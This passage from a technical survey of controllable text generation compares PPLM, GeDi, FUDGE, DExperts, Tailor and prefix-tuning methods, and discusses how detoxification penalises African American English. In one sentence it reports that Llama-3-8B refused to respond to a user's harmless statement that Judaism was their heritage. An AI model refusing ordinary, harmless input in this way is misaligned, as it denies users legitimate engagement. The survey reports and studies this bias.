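| Version | On topic | Topic fluency | Right sentiment | Sentiment fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
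| GPT-2, unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, best texts kept | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, best texts kept | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topic, the gradient accounts for most of the improvement. For sentiment, keeping the best unsteered texts works as well as steering and leaves them much more fluent, but only combining the two gives a strong result. The gain is smaller when measured with a separate sentiment classifier, from 52.2% for plain GPT-2 to 78.8% for the full system.

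The percentages from human annotators depend on which texts they saw side by side. The full system scored 73.7% on sentiment when compared with its own weaker versions, but 61.1% when compared with a simpler method that reweights the next token directly. Compared with CTRL, the much larger model with built-in attribute labels, it did slightly better on topic (56.0% to 50.0%) and slightly worse on sentiment (70.0% to 76.7%).

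Success varied by topic, from 27.2% for military to 69.4% for politics. With prompts designed to provoke racist text, PPLM reduced the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6%.

The original work provides only sample texts, with no scores, for combinations of attributes, and the samples don't show reliable joint control. One combines winter, politics, kitchen and positive sentiment. It opens with Vladimir Putin signing a law on state oil companies, then abruptly switches to enthusiastic text about frozen food. All the attributes are arguably present, but in different parts of the text. Another sample, meant to cover space, law and science in a negative tone, discusses whether the universe could produce intelligent life. It contains "argument" and "will", both on the legal word list, but nothing about law.

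The first systematic scores came later, including those from Gu and colleagues, which varied widely between combinations on the eight-combination test. Gu and colleagues attribute the weakening of attributes in systems like PPLM to interference between controllers.

### The cost in time and fluency

Ten updates per token require at least ten forward and backward passes through the language model. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token with PPLM and 0.060 seconds without steering, making PPLM about 52 times slower. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) found an even larger gap on GPT-2 large, where PPLM took 25.39 seconds to generate a continuation of up to 20 tokens, compared with 0.094 seconds without steering. Generating ten texts and keeping only one multiplies the computation further.

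Reports differ on how much PPLM harms fluency. In sentiment tests by Liu, Sap and colleagues, perplexity rose from 29 to 142 with positive steering and to 182 with negative steering. Control was also weak. With positive steering, 52.7% of continuations from neutral prompts were positive, barely above the 50.0% without steering.

These figures probably make PPLM look worse than it is. Liu, Sap and colleagues used a step size of 0.20, almost seven times the original setting for sentiment. They had chosen it for reducing toxicity, and PPLM was too slow for them to repeat the search for sentiment. When Krause and colleagues had people rate continuations of book passages on a five-point scale, PPLM raised positivity from 3.18 to 3.53 when the target was positive and lowered it to 2.62 when the target was negative. The positive texts read about as much like a book as the unsteered ones (4.14 and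 4.18), and the negative ones slightly less so (3.96).

### Why no fixed weights suit every combination

PPLM users must choose how strongly to steer the text. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (2021) found that the step size, the KL weight and the mixing exponent all affect the output. With several attributes, the user must also decide how much weight to give each one.

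Even with one attribute, the right strength depends on the prompt. Dathathri and colleagues had to raise the step size from 0.01 to 0.02 or 0.03 for unlikely pairs of prompt and topic, such as "The potato" and religion. But at 0.03, some of their science texts had already degenerated into "experiment experiment experiment". Stopping the updates after 20 tokens reduced the repetition but left the rest of the text unsteered.

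Sometimes no weights will do even for a single combination. Suppose there are three candidate texts, and a classifier gives these probabilities:

| Candidate | Business | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Only C is more likely than not to have each attribute, but a weighted sum of the log-probabilities never ranks it first, whatever the weights. A ranks first when business has the higher weight, B ranks first when positive does, and A and B tie ahead of C when the weights are equal. PPLM might still produce C occasionally because it samples its tokens.

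Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints*, identify this as a general weakness of weighted sums. They add that searching for good weights takes a lot of computation, and that an objective measured on a small scale can be ignored. In a translation example, every fixed weighting they tried improved only one of the two objectives.

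Their solution is to set a threshold for each attribute, such as a probability of at least 0.5, and let the weights change during generation. If $f_i$ is the negative log-probability of an attribute and $\epsilon_i$ its limit, the weight follows

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(f_i - \epsilon_i)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast it adapts. The weight grows while the text misses the threshold and shrinks once the text meets it. A threshold of 0.5 also means much the same thing for every combination, provided the classifiers are accurate, whereas a weight of 3 does not. The method revises a whole sentence at once over 100 steps of gradient descent, and repeats the process for several possible lengths, so it is still expensive.

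### What replaced PPLM

PPLM is now mostly a historical baseline. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, and *DExperts* both steer by changing next-token probabilities directly, without computing gradients during generation. In the tests above, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, over 30 times faster than PPLM.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) extended the adaptive weights of Kumar and colleagues and moved the gradient updates to token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Working in this smaller space made longer texts feasible.

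K-Steering is PPLM's closest modern descendant. It trains one classifier for all the attributes and uses the classifier's gradient to shift the model's hidden activations. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested it on instruction-following models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using a single step in the main experiments. In 15 comparisons on conversational tones and debating styles, K-Steering beat both rival steering methods 13 times, tied for first once and lost once.

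The average gain in the target attributes' probabilities still shrank as attributes were added. For conversational tones in OLMo-2-7B, the gain was 0.37 with one attribute, 0.21 with two and 0.09 with three. Part of the drop comes from the measure. The classifier's probabilities add up to one, so three target tones can't average more than 0.33.

K-Steering is also less flexible than PPLM. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that K-Steering's classifier works only for a fixed set of attributes. The method still required tuning, too. Oozeer and colleagues searched for a new steering strength for every combination of attributes, using another language model to check that the text stayed coherent.

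Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the stored keys and values, as PPLM does, but without gradients. They make the edit only once, after the model has read the prompt, using vectors computed in advance, so it adds almost nothing to the running time. They used the method to change how models reason, though, so it is unclear how well it would control sentiment and topic together.

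## GeDi: reweighting each next token with small language models

Krause and colleagues built GeDi (short for "generative discriminator") at Salesforce Research in 2020. It uses a second, smaller language model to estimate how well each candidate token fits the attribute, then adjusts the large model's final next-token probabilities accordingly. Because GeDi doesn't change the large model's hidden states, it avoids the repeated passes through that model that PPLM needs.

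### Turning a language model into a classifier

The small model is *class-conditional*. It learns from labeled texts that each start with a control code, such as the word "positive" or "negative", and it predicts the next token in a text of that kind. CTRL works in the same way, but CTRL writes the text itself. GeDi runs its small model twice on the text so far, once with the code for the desired attribute $c$ and once with the code for its opposite $\bar c$, and compares the results using Bayes' rule:

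$$p(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{p(c)\, s(c)}{p(c)\, s(c) + p(\bar c)\, s(\bar c)}, \qquad s(c) = p_\theta(x_{1:t} \mid c)^{\alpha/t}$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including a candidate for token $t$, $p_\theta$ is the small model, $s$ is the small model's score for that text under a given code, and $p(c)$ is the prior probability of the attribute, usually 0.5. The exact rule has no exponent, but Krause and colleagues divide by the length $t$ because this gave more reliable results for texts of varying length. The model learns the scale $\alpha$ in training.

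The comparison cancels out whatever the two codes have in common. A small model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability with either code, so GeDi does not treat the word as a sign of sentiment or boost it. Annotators thought that 55% to 65% of the texts resembled film reviews when Krause and colleagues had such models continue book passages directly, but only 2% to 16% did when the same models just guided GPT-2 XL.

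GeDi also takes little compute. An ordinary classifier would have to process the text again for every candidate token, which means tens of thousands of passes per step. A language model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, so GeDi needs only two passes, both through a model less than a quarter the size of GPT-2 XL. This is why GeDi is much faster than PPLM.

### One step with three candidates

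GeDi multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the attribute's probability, raised to a power $\omega$:

$$p_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \propto p_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p(c \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

Suppose the target is positive sentiment and the text so far ends with "and the wedding was". The next token is the twentieth, the first nineteen are equally likely under both codes, and $\alpha$ is 1. The table uses hypothetical numbers and only three candidates.

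| Candidate | Large model | Small model, positive code | Small model, negative code | p(positive) | Result, ω = 1 | Result, ω = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.529 | 32.3% | 88.8% |
| ruined | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.471 | 57.5% | 5.6% |
| filmed | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 10.2% | 5.5% |

The small model assigns "lovely" ten times the probability in a positive text that it does in a negative one. But GeDi divides the log-probabilities by the text's length, and "lovely" is only one token in twenty, so the probability that the text is positive rises only to 0.529. The same word has a much larger effect near the start of a text, where $t$ is small. With $\omega = 1$, "ruined" is still the most likely next token. The default of $\omega = 30$ compensates for the division by length.

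GeDi then ranks the candidates by $p(c \mid x_{1:t})$ and keeps tokens from the top until their reweighted probabilities add up to at least 0.2. It also keeps every token that puts the attribute's probability above 0.8, since there is little reason to remove a word from a text that is already clearly positive. In the example, the reweighted probability of "lovely" alone exceeds 0.2 and no candidate brings the attribute's probability to 0.8, so the filter removes both "ruined" and "filmed".

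A higher power makes the text less fluent because the large model's probabilities have less influence on the choice of word. At $\omega = 30$, "lovely" gains a factor of about 32 over "ruined". At 60, the factor would be about 1,000, enough to make a positive word as likely as a negative one to which the large model gives a thousand times the probability.

Reports differ on how much fluency GeDi loses at its usual settings. Liu, Sap and colleagues used GeDi to detoxify GPT-2 large on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations for each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 21.7%, but perplexity rose from 25 to 60. In contrast, Krause and colleagues' human raters gave the detoxified text 3.44 out of 4 for linguistic quality, compared with 3.23 for plain GPT-2 XL. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token, while Liu, Sap and colleagues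 sampled, which gives strange words more chances to appear.

### Training the small model

A model trained only to predict text is often a mediocre classifier. Krause and colleagues therefore train the small model with two losses. The generative loss is the usual one for language models, with the control code $c$ of each training text included in the input:

$$\mathcal{L}_g = \operatorname{mean}\Bigl[-\tfrac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid c)\Bigr]$$

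The mean covers all the training texts, and $T$ is the length of each text in tokens.

The discriminative loss penalizes the model when Bayes' rule, applied to the finished text, gives the correct code a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \operatorname{mean}\Bigl[-\log p_\theta(c \mid x_{1:T})\Bigr]$$

The total loss is $\lambda \mathcal{L}_g + (1-\lambda)\mathcal{L}_d$, where $\lambda$ was 0.6 for sentiment and toxicity and 0.8 for topic. Adding the discriminative loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ made the small model better at classifying text but worse at predicting it.

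The mixed loss helped most with topics. A separate classifier assigned the right topic to 74% of the texts generated with the mixed loss ($\lambda = 0.8$) and 61% of those generated with the generative loss alone. For sentiment, the generative loss gave slightly stronger control. Its positive texts scored 3.85 on a five-point scale of positivity, compared with 3.65 for the mixed loss and 3.18 for plain GPT-2 XL. However, the negative texts from the generative loss read less like passages from a book.

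For topics, the codes are "true" and "false", followed by the name of a topic. The small model learns whether the name matches the text. Because the name is just a word in the input, users can also try topics that were absent from training, such as "climate" or "space". This worked well after short, neutral prompts and less well after longer ones. For the four AG News topics, human raters scored relevance from 1 to 5:

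| Topic | GPT-2 XL | With GeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.95 | 4.41 |
| Science and technology | 1.97 | 3.45 |
| Sports | 1.31 | 3.81 |
| World | 2.75 | 3.99 |

When used for detoxification, GeDi sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence, probably because the small model could not assign a high probability to a text being non-toxic until the text had ended. Krause and colleagues fixed this by raising the prior probability that a text is non-toxic to about 0.88. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17.

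### Combining attributes, and two variants

Krause and colleagues suggested combining several attributes by multiplying their factors, but did not test it:

$$p_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a_1, \dots, a_n) \propto p_{LM}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

If each attribute has its own small model, each model adds two passes per token. Multiplying the models' probabilities is the same shortcut that fails on unfinished text when attributes depend on each other, and later tests found that GeDi loses accuracy when controlling several attributes at once. If each attribute also had its own filter, the sentiment and topic filters might keep no tokens in common.

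FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) replaces the small language model with a classifier that reads unfinished texts. Yang and Klein (2021) train the classifier on the beginnings of labeled texts, cut off after each token and given the label of the whole text, so it learns to predict the label of the finished text. To save time, FUDGE scores only the 200 tokens that the large model ranks as most likely.

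For several attributes, FUDGE adds up the log-probabilities, which assumes that the attributes are conditionally independent. Yang and Klein tested this on 154 lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, asking the system to follow each with a second line that had the right meter and rhyme and ended a sentence. FUDGE met all three conditions 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and 0% for PPLM. Meter, rhyme and sentence endings are roughly independent, so this test fits FUDGE's assumption much better than generating positive business news would.

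*DExperts*, by Liu, Sap and colleagues, uses two small language models. One, the expert, learned from texts with the attribute, and the other, the anti-expert, from texts with its opposite:

$$\tilde p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{p^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of control. The ratio covers only the candidate token, whereas GeDi's probability covers the whole text so far. *DExperts* also removes unlikely tokens from the large model's list before applying the small models, so they can't bring back a nonsensical word. In the detoxification test above, its largest version lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 12.8%, with a perplexity of only 32. Liu, Sap and colleagues note that several experts could be combined by adding their scores, but they didn't try it.

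*UniDetox* (2025) re-tested *DExperts* on models with about 7 billion parameters and found that the results varied by model, with poor detoxification on OPT-6.7B.

### Dialect, an attribute nobody asked to control

A controller can also change an attribute it was not meant to control, if that attribute is correlated with the labels in its training data. Detoxification affects dialect in this way. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar and, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), over 30 million speakers.

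In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text, and generating ten texts and keeping the least toxic. They measured how well the detoxified models predicted three sets of non-toxic tweets. One set was in what they call White-Aligned English, a second had African American English (AAE) versions of the same tweets, and a third had 1,000 tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

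Perplexity rose on all three sets, partly because the training data were online comments and the tests used tweets. But it rose more on AAE and on tweets that mentioned minorities. With PPLM, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on White-Aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

For GeDi, Xu and colleagues also varied the power $\omega$. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. The formula shows why the gap grows so fast. If the average $\log p(\text{non-toxic} \mid x_{1:t})$ is lower for AAE by some amount $\delta$, then steering multiplies the ratio of the two perplexities by roughly

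$$e^{\omega \delta}$$

leaving aside the rescaling of the probabilities. Even a small $\delta$ becomes a large gap when $\omega$ is high.

These perplexities exaggerate the harm to generated text because they were measured on existing tweets, which can contain words that GeDi suppresses. When the model generates its own text, it can use other words. At GeDi's default weight of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite on every set, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison.

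They also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from each detoxified model with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. Detoxified models wrote worse continuations for AAE prompts, especially in staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic only half as often for AAE prompts as for White-Aligned ones. The sample is small, and raters unfamiliar with AAE may have misjudged some continuations.

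### Labels that depend on dialect

The cause lies largely in the toxicity labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap et al. (2019) found that features of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in AAE offensive as other tweets. Xu and colleagues give two reasons for the correlation. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear often in toxic text.

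*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

GeDi is especially sensitive to such correlations because it uses ratios. Suppose an AAE expression appears in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of the others. The leakage into a steering vector depends on the difference between these shares, which is only 0.001. But GeDi's small model learns that the expression is twice as likely in toxic text, as it would for a word that appears in 20% of toxic comments and 10% of the others, so a dialect's rarity does not reduce the effect.

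Retraining the large model on cleaner data doesn't avoid the problem if a biased classifier is used to filter it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text after removing documents with high Perspective API toxicity scores. The strictest filter left 22% of the documents. Filtering hurt the models' predictions more for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for White-Aligned ones, and AAE already made up only 0.07% of the unfiltered documents. The unfiltered model had predicted texts about male and female actors equally well, but filtering created a gap between them.

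The same bias affects the measurements. After strong detoxification, human annotators disagreed with most of the remaining high toxicity scores. Perspective API still rated some texts from the most strictly filtered model as probably toxic, and 30.2% of those texts contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues also had the models continue tweets in each dialect and compared the automatic scores with human ratings. The automatic columns give the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, and the human columns give average toxicity from 0 to 1, based on 100 samples per cell.

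| Model | Automatic, AAE | Automatic, White-Aligned | Human, AAE | Human, White-Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective API's toxicity scores are higher after AAE prompts, but the human ratings don't show the same increase. The human ratings have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could miss a small difference, but they don't support the gap in the automatic scores. Gu and colleagues use the same service to score non-toxicity in the eight-combination test, so a system could raise its score by avoiding minority dialects and identity terms. The service will close on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and nobody will be able to repeat these measurements exactly after that.

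Perplexity can also miss bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts at least a share $\epsilon$ of finished texts, it can raise the loss on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$ per token. A filter that accepts a quarter of all texts can therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.014 per token, even if it rejects every text about women. This makes a small gap in loss weak evidence of fairness, although a large gap is still good evidence of bias.

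### Remedies and newer models

Better labels are the most direct remedy. Sap et al. found that annotators who knew a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to label it offensive. But relabeling large datasets is expensive. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) instead corrects the output. It treats toxicity and social bias as the same kind of problem and adjusts for both as the model generates text.

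Xu and colleagues predicted that controlling sentiment would have similar side effects, and later work on emotion classifiers supports this. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best classifiers predicted anger and disgust too often in African American English (AAE), and that GPT-4o-mini missed joy in AAE 3.5 to 4 times as often as in general American English. A controller trained on such labels would tend to avoid AAE when asked for cheerful text.

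Identity terms still cause problems in chat models. In an example from *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user's harmless statement that Judaism was their heritage and identity.

Modern chat models can also pick up a preference between dialects from reward models, which score candidate answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers in standard English and in AAE. All were less accurate on AAE, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Even when the prompt was in AAE, all 17 scored answers in standard English higher. However, a rule-based program produced the AAE text, and speakers rated such translations only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The models showed no consistent preference on human-written text, so clumsy translation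 may explain some of the penalty.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* avoids this weakness by starting from real AAE tweets and translating them into standard English. Six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters all assigned a higher probability to the standard English continuation of a tweet than to the AAE one, even when the tweet began in AAE. But another language model wrote the translations, and language models can usually predict such text easily.

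The same work then tested a steering vector for dialect as a remedy. The vector is the average difference between hidden states for 7,000 tweets and their translations. Each tweet and its translation have the same content, so the vector should capture little besides dialect. Given a choice between two continuations of AAE text, the models picked the AAE one 30% to 44% of the time without steering and 50% to 66% with it. Their choices for standard English changed by less than 3 percentage points.

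Three native speakers, who were members of the research team but didn't know which texts were steered, compared continuations for 200 prompts. They judged the steered text a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered text in 9.8%. The experiments controlled only dialect, so it is unknown whether the vector would still work alongside a controller that suppresses toxicity.

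## Tailor: joining separately trained prompts

PPLM and GeDi both need extra computation for every token they generate. Soft prompts move most of that work into training. Tailor (Yang et al., 2022) has one soft prompt for each attribute, consisting of 128 vectors of 768 numbers each. Each prompt therefore has 98,304 numbers, or 0.08% of the parameter count of the smallest GPT-2.

To train the prompt for Mexican food, Tailor places it in front of reviews of Mexican restaurants and adjusts it to make those reviews as probable as possible:

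$$\max_{S} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid S, x_{<t})$$

Here $S$ is the prompt and $x$ is a review of $T$ tokens. The reviews need only a food label. Adding an attribute later means training one more prompt.

### Two prompts in a row

The simplest way to get a positive review of Mexican food is to put the two prompts one after the other, ahead of the text. Yang and colleagues tried this on Yelp reviews with all six combinations of two sentiments and three types of food. For each combination, the system continued 15 short openings 100 times each, and separate classifiers checked sentiment and food. The table gives the percentage of texts that had the right attribute.

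| Method | Sentiment | Food | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one attribute | 93.8 | 83.9 | – | 46 |
| Two prompts joined | 87.9 | 64.5 | 76.2 | 55 |
| Joined, with mask and renumbering | 87.5 | 70.1 | 78.8 | 53 |
| Joined, with connector (blended pseudo-labels) | 93.3 | 74.7 | 84.0 | 51 |
| Joined, with connector (single pseudo-labels) | 93.0 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 53 |

Joining the prompts lowered the sentiment score by 6 points and the food score by 19, and made the text less fluent. The share of texts with both attributes could be anywhere from 52.4% to 64.5%. The food scores are less reliable than the sentiment scores because the food classifier was weaker, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 83.4 out of 100, compared with 97.1 for sentiment.

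The order of the prompts also mattered. For negative reviews of American food, each attribute scored about 3 points higher when its prompt came second, next to the text, than when it came first (80.1 versus 76.9 for sentiment, and 59.9 versus 56.5 for food). This difference was much smaller than the 19 points that food lost on average when the prompts were joined.

### A mask and new position numbers

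Each prompt is trained alone, and joining two of them changes how GPT-2 processes the second in two ways. GPT-2 treats a soft prompt like ordinary text, so the second prompt's vectors attend to those of the first. The second prompt also moves from positions 1–128 to positions 129–256, and GPT-2 adds a different vector to its input at each position.

Tailor can reverse both changes without any training. An attention layer compares each token's *query* vector with the keys of the tokens before it, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Tailor adds a mask $M$ to the scores:

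$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

$Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, and $d$ is the length of a key. The mask is $-\infty$ where a vector in the second prompt would attend to the first prompt, and 0 everywhere else. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the attention weights at the masked positions are zero. The text that follows can still attend to both prompts.

Tailor then numbers both prompts from 1 to 128 and starts the text at 129, where it started in training. Each prompt now produces the same keys and values as it would alone, so swapping the prompts can't change anything. The swap test confirmed this, with scores of 79.1 for sentiment and 60.7 for food in either order.

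The average over all six combinations rose from 76.2 to 78.8, entirely because of better control over food. Renumbering alone gave 78.4 and the mask alone 77.8. Most of the drop in control from joining the prompts remained, probably because the model still had to generate text from two prompts at once, which it had never done in training.

### A connector that learns from guessed labels

To get the separately trained prompts to work together, Tailor adds a third set of 128 vectors, the *connector*, between the two prompts and the text. Ideally, the connector would be trained on reviews labeled for both sentiment and food. Each review has only one of these labels, so Tailor uses a classifier to predict the other.

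1. Take a review labeled only "Mexican".
2. Ask a sentiment classifier, trained on the sentiment-labeled reviews, whether it is positive or negative. The answer is a *pseudo-label*.
3. Put the prompt for Mexican food, the prompt for the guessed sentiment and the connector in front of the review.
4. Adjust only the connector to make the review more probable.

Reviews labeled only for sentiment get a guessed food type in the same way. One connector works for every pair of prompts, and it brought control of both attributes nearly back to the level of a single prompt. The text remained somewhat less fluent.

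Yang and colleagues also tried blending the prompts in proportion to the classifier's probabilities. A review classified as 60% Mexican and 40% American would get a 60:40 mixture of those two prompts. This worked equally well for sentiment but was 6.6 points worse for food, probably because the food classifier was less certain, so the connector trained on many mixtures that never occur during generation.

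Guessed labels, or pseudo-labels, are also useful outside Tailor. A rival method that inserts small trainable layers into GPT-2 scored 81.7 on average with the same pseudo-labels, compared with 69.1 when it instead applied single-attribute models to the text one after another, without pseudo-labels.

The guesses have to be accurate, however. When Yang and colleagues cut the training data to 150 examples, the connector raised the sentiment score from 74.4 to 83.6 but lowered the food score from 61.8 to 59.2. The classifiers were trained on the same small datasets, so many of the guessed food types were probably wrong.

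Pseudo-labels also copy any dependence the classifier finds between topic and sentiment. If it labels 80% of business articles negative, the connector trains on four negative business articles for every positive one. The topic prompt alone then predicts much of the negative wording, so training does little to strengthen the sentiment prompt. Classifier errors can add dependence that isn't in the articles. For example, a classifier that treats "inflation" as a negative word would pair a cheerful report on falling inflation with the negative prompt.

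The Yelp experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem, because food and sentiment were almost independent in its data. Classification was also easy, since all the training texts were restaurant reviews. In the usual setup with IMDb and AG News, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews would have to be applied to news.

Another test removed positive reviews of Mexican food from the connector's training data. Tailor scored 89.9 on that combination, compared with 91.6 when the connector was trained on it and 87.5 with only the mask and renumbering, so the connector kept a little over half of its benefit. But the test covered only one combination, which was an easy one, and the prompts for positive sentiment and Mexican food were already trained, so it was less demanding than testing a combination missing from all the training data.

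### Training prefixes against each other

*Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2022) trains each attribute's prefix using texts that lack the attribute as well as texts that have it. Ordinary training trains the positive prefix only on positive texts. The new method trains the positive and negative prefixes together and adds a version of GeDi's discriminative loss, but unlike in GeDi, the prefixes steer GPT-2 medium directly. The total loss weights the discriminative loss at 0.2 and ordinary text prediction at 0.8.

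The extra term helped most when an aspect had many attributes. Topic relevance rose from 56.5% to 90.3% with 14 topics from DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, and from 85.5% to 91.6% with the four AG News topics.

For joint control, Qian and colleagues compared joining separately trained prefixes with training all of them together. Joint training has the same difficulty as Tailor's connector, because each text is labeled for only one aspect. An encoder predicts which prefix fits the unlabeled aspect, and that prefix is then trained alongside the one for the labeled aspect. The sentiment labels came from Amazon reviews and the topic labels from DBpedia.

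| Target sentiment | Method | Sentiment | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Joined | 66.0 | 64.9 | 18.2 |
| Negative | Trained together | 81.2 | 76.9 | 41.3 |
| Positive | Joined | 81.8 | 71.2 | 16.8 |
| Positive | Trained together | 88.9 | 73.1 | 38.5 |

Perplexity more than doubled, although Qian and colleagues describe the loss of linguistic quality as modest. For positive texts, the topic score improved by only 2 points in exchange. The encoder also had to predict the sentiment of encyclopedia entries, most of which express none.

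Unlike Tailor's prompts, these prefixes worked equally well in either order. This is because each prefix consists of keys and values fed directly into every attention layer, so the prefixes never attend to each other and have no position numbers. Attention takes a weighted average of the values, which doesn't depend on their order.

Training against the opposite attribute doesn't remove what a prefix picks up from the rest of its dataset. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, try to separate the two with a *general prefix*, trained on the whole dataset regardless of label. If $z_a$ are the next-token scores with the attribute's prefix and $z_g$ those with the general one, the method uses

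$$z = \alpha z_a - (\alpha - 1) z_g$$

with $\alpha$ above 1. Anything the two prefixes share keeps its original strength, since $\alpha - (\alpha - 1) = 1$, while whatever is specific to the attribute's prefix grows by a factor of $\alpha$. That works well against skew. If all news is equally gloomy, the topic becomes stronger and the gloom doesn't.

Combining prefixes this way can strengthen the dependence between topic and sentiment. Suppose the business prefix adds 0.8 units of negativity and the general prefix adds 0.5. With $\alpha = 2$, the result is $2 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 1.1$ units, more than the business prefix adds on its own.

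In tests with sentiment, topic and non-toxicity, the method of Ma and colleagues reached an average relevance of 86.5. Contrastive prefixes scored 77.0 when trained separately and then joined, and 81.3 when trained together. Ma and colleagues trained each of their prefixes separately, so an attribute could be added without retraining the others.

### Interference between uncorrelated prefixes

Prefixes interfere with each other partly because attention weights must add up to one. If the text and one prefix have equal total weight before the softmax rescales them, the prefix gets half of the attention. If a second prefix with the same weight is added, each prefix gets only a third.

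Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, turn this into a lower bound. They define interference as the distance between two hidden states, one produced by prefixes trained separately and the other by prefixes trained together on texts labeled for both aspects. For two prefixes and one attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer), the bound is

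$$\text{interference} > (t_1 - \alpha_1)\,\lVert \Delta h_1 \rVert + (t_2 - \alpha_2)\,\lVert \Delta h_2 \rVert$$

Here $t_1$ is the share of attention the first prefix gets alone, $\alpha_1$ is its smaller share when both prefixes are present, and $\lVert \Delta h_1 \rVert$ is the size of its contribution to the output. Each term is the attention a prefix loses multiplied by the size of its contribution. In the example above, each prefix loses $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$ of the total attention.

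The proof depends on an assumption that Huang and colleagues justify only by intuition. Prefixes trained together must move the hidden state further from its original value than the two separate prefixes do *added up*:

$$\lVert \tilde h_{12} - \bar h_{12} \rVert > \lVert \hat h_1 - \bar h_1 \rVert + \lVert \hat h_2 - \bar h_2 \rVert$$

The tilde marks prefixes trained together, the hats mark separately trained ones, and the bars mark the model's original output. This assumption is strong, and it is false if the ideal way to combine two attributes is to add their shifts, because the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. For example, two perpendicular shifts of length 1 add up to a shift of length 1.41, not 2. A later step in the proof can also fail if a prefix pushes strongly against the model's original output.

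So the bound doesn't establish that separately trained prefixes must interfere. It also concerns hidden states, which can differ without making the text miss an attribute. The evidence that interference grows with depth comes from measurements on Yelp, where the distance increased as Huang and colleagues inserted prefixes into more layers.

Their remedy, Prompt Gating, keeps the added vectors small. It places prompts at the input and, after each attention layer, adds more trained vectors at the prompts' positions. It then multiplies the result by *gates*, which are trained numbers between 0 and 1. Each attribute is still trained separately. The next table compares methods on BART-large, an encoder-decoder model, again with Yelp sentiment and food. Scores are averages over the two aspects.

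| Method | One attribute | Two attributes | Perplexity with two |
|---|---|---|---|
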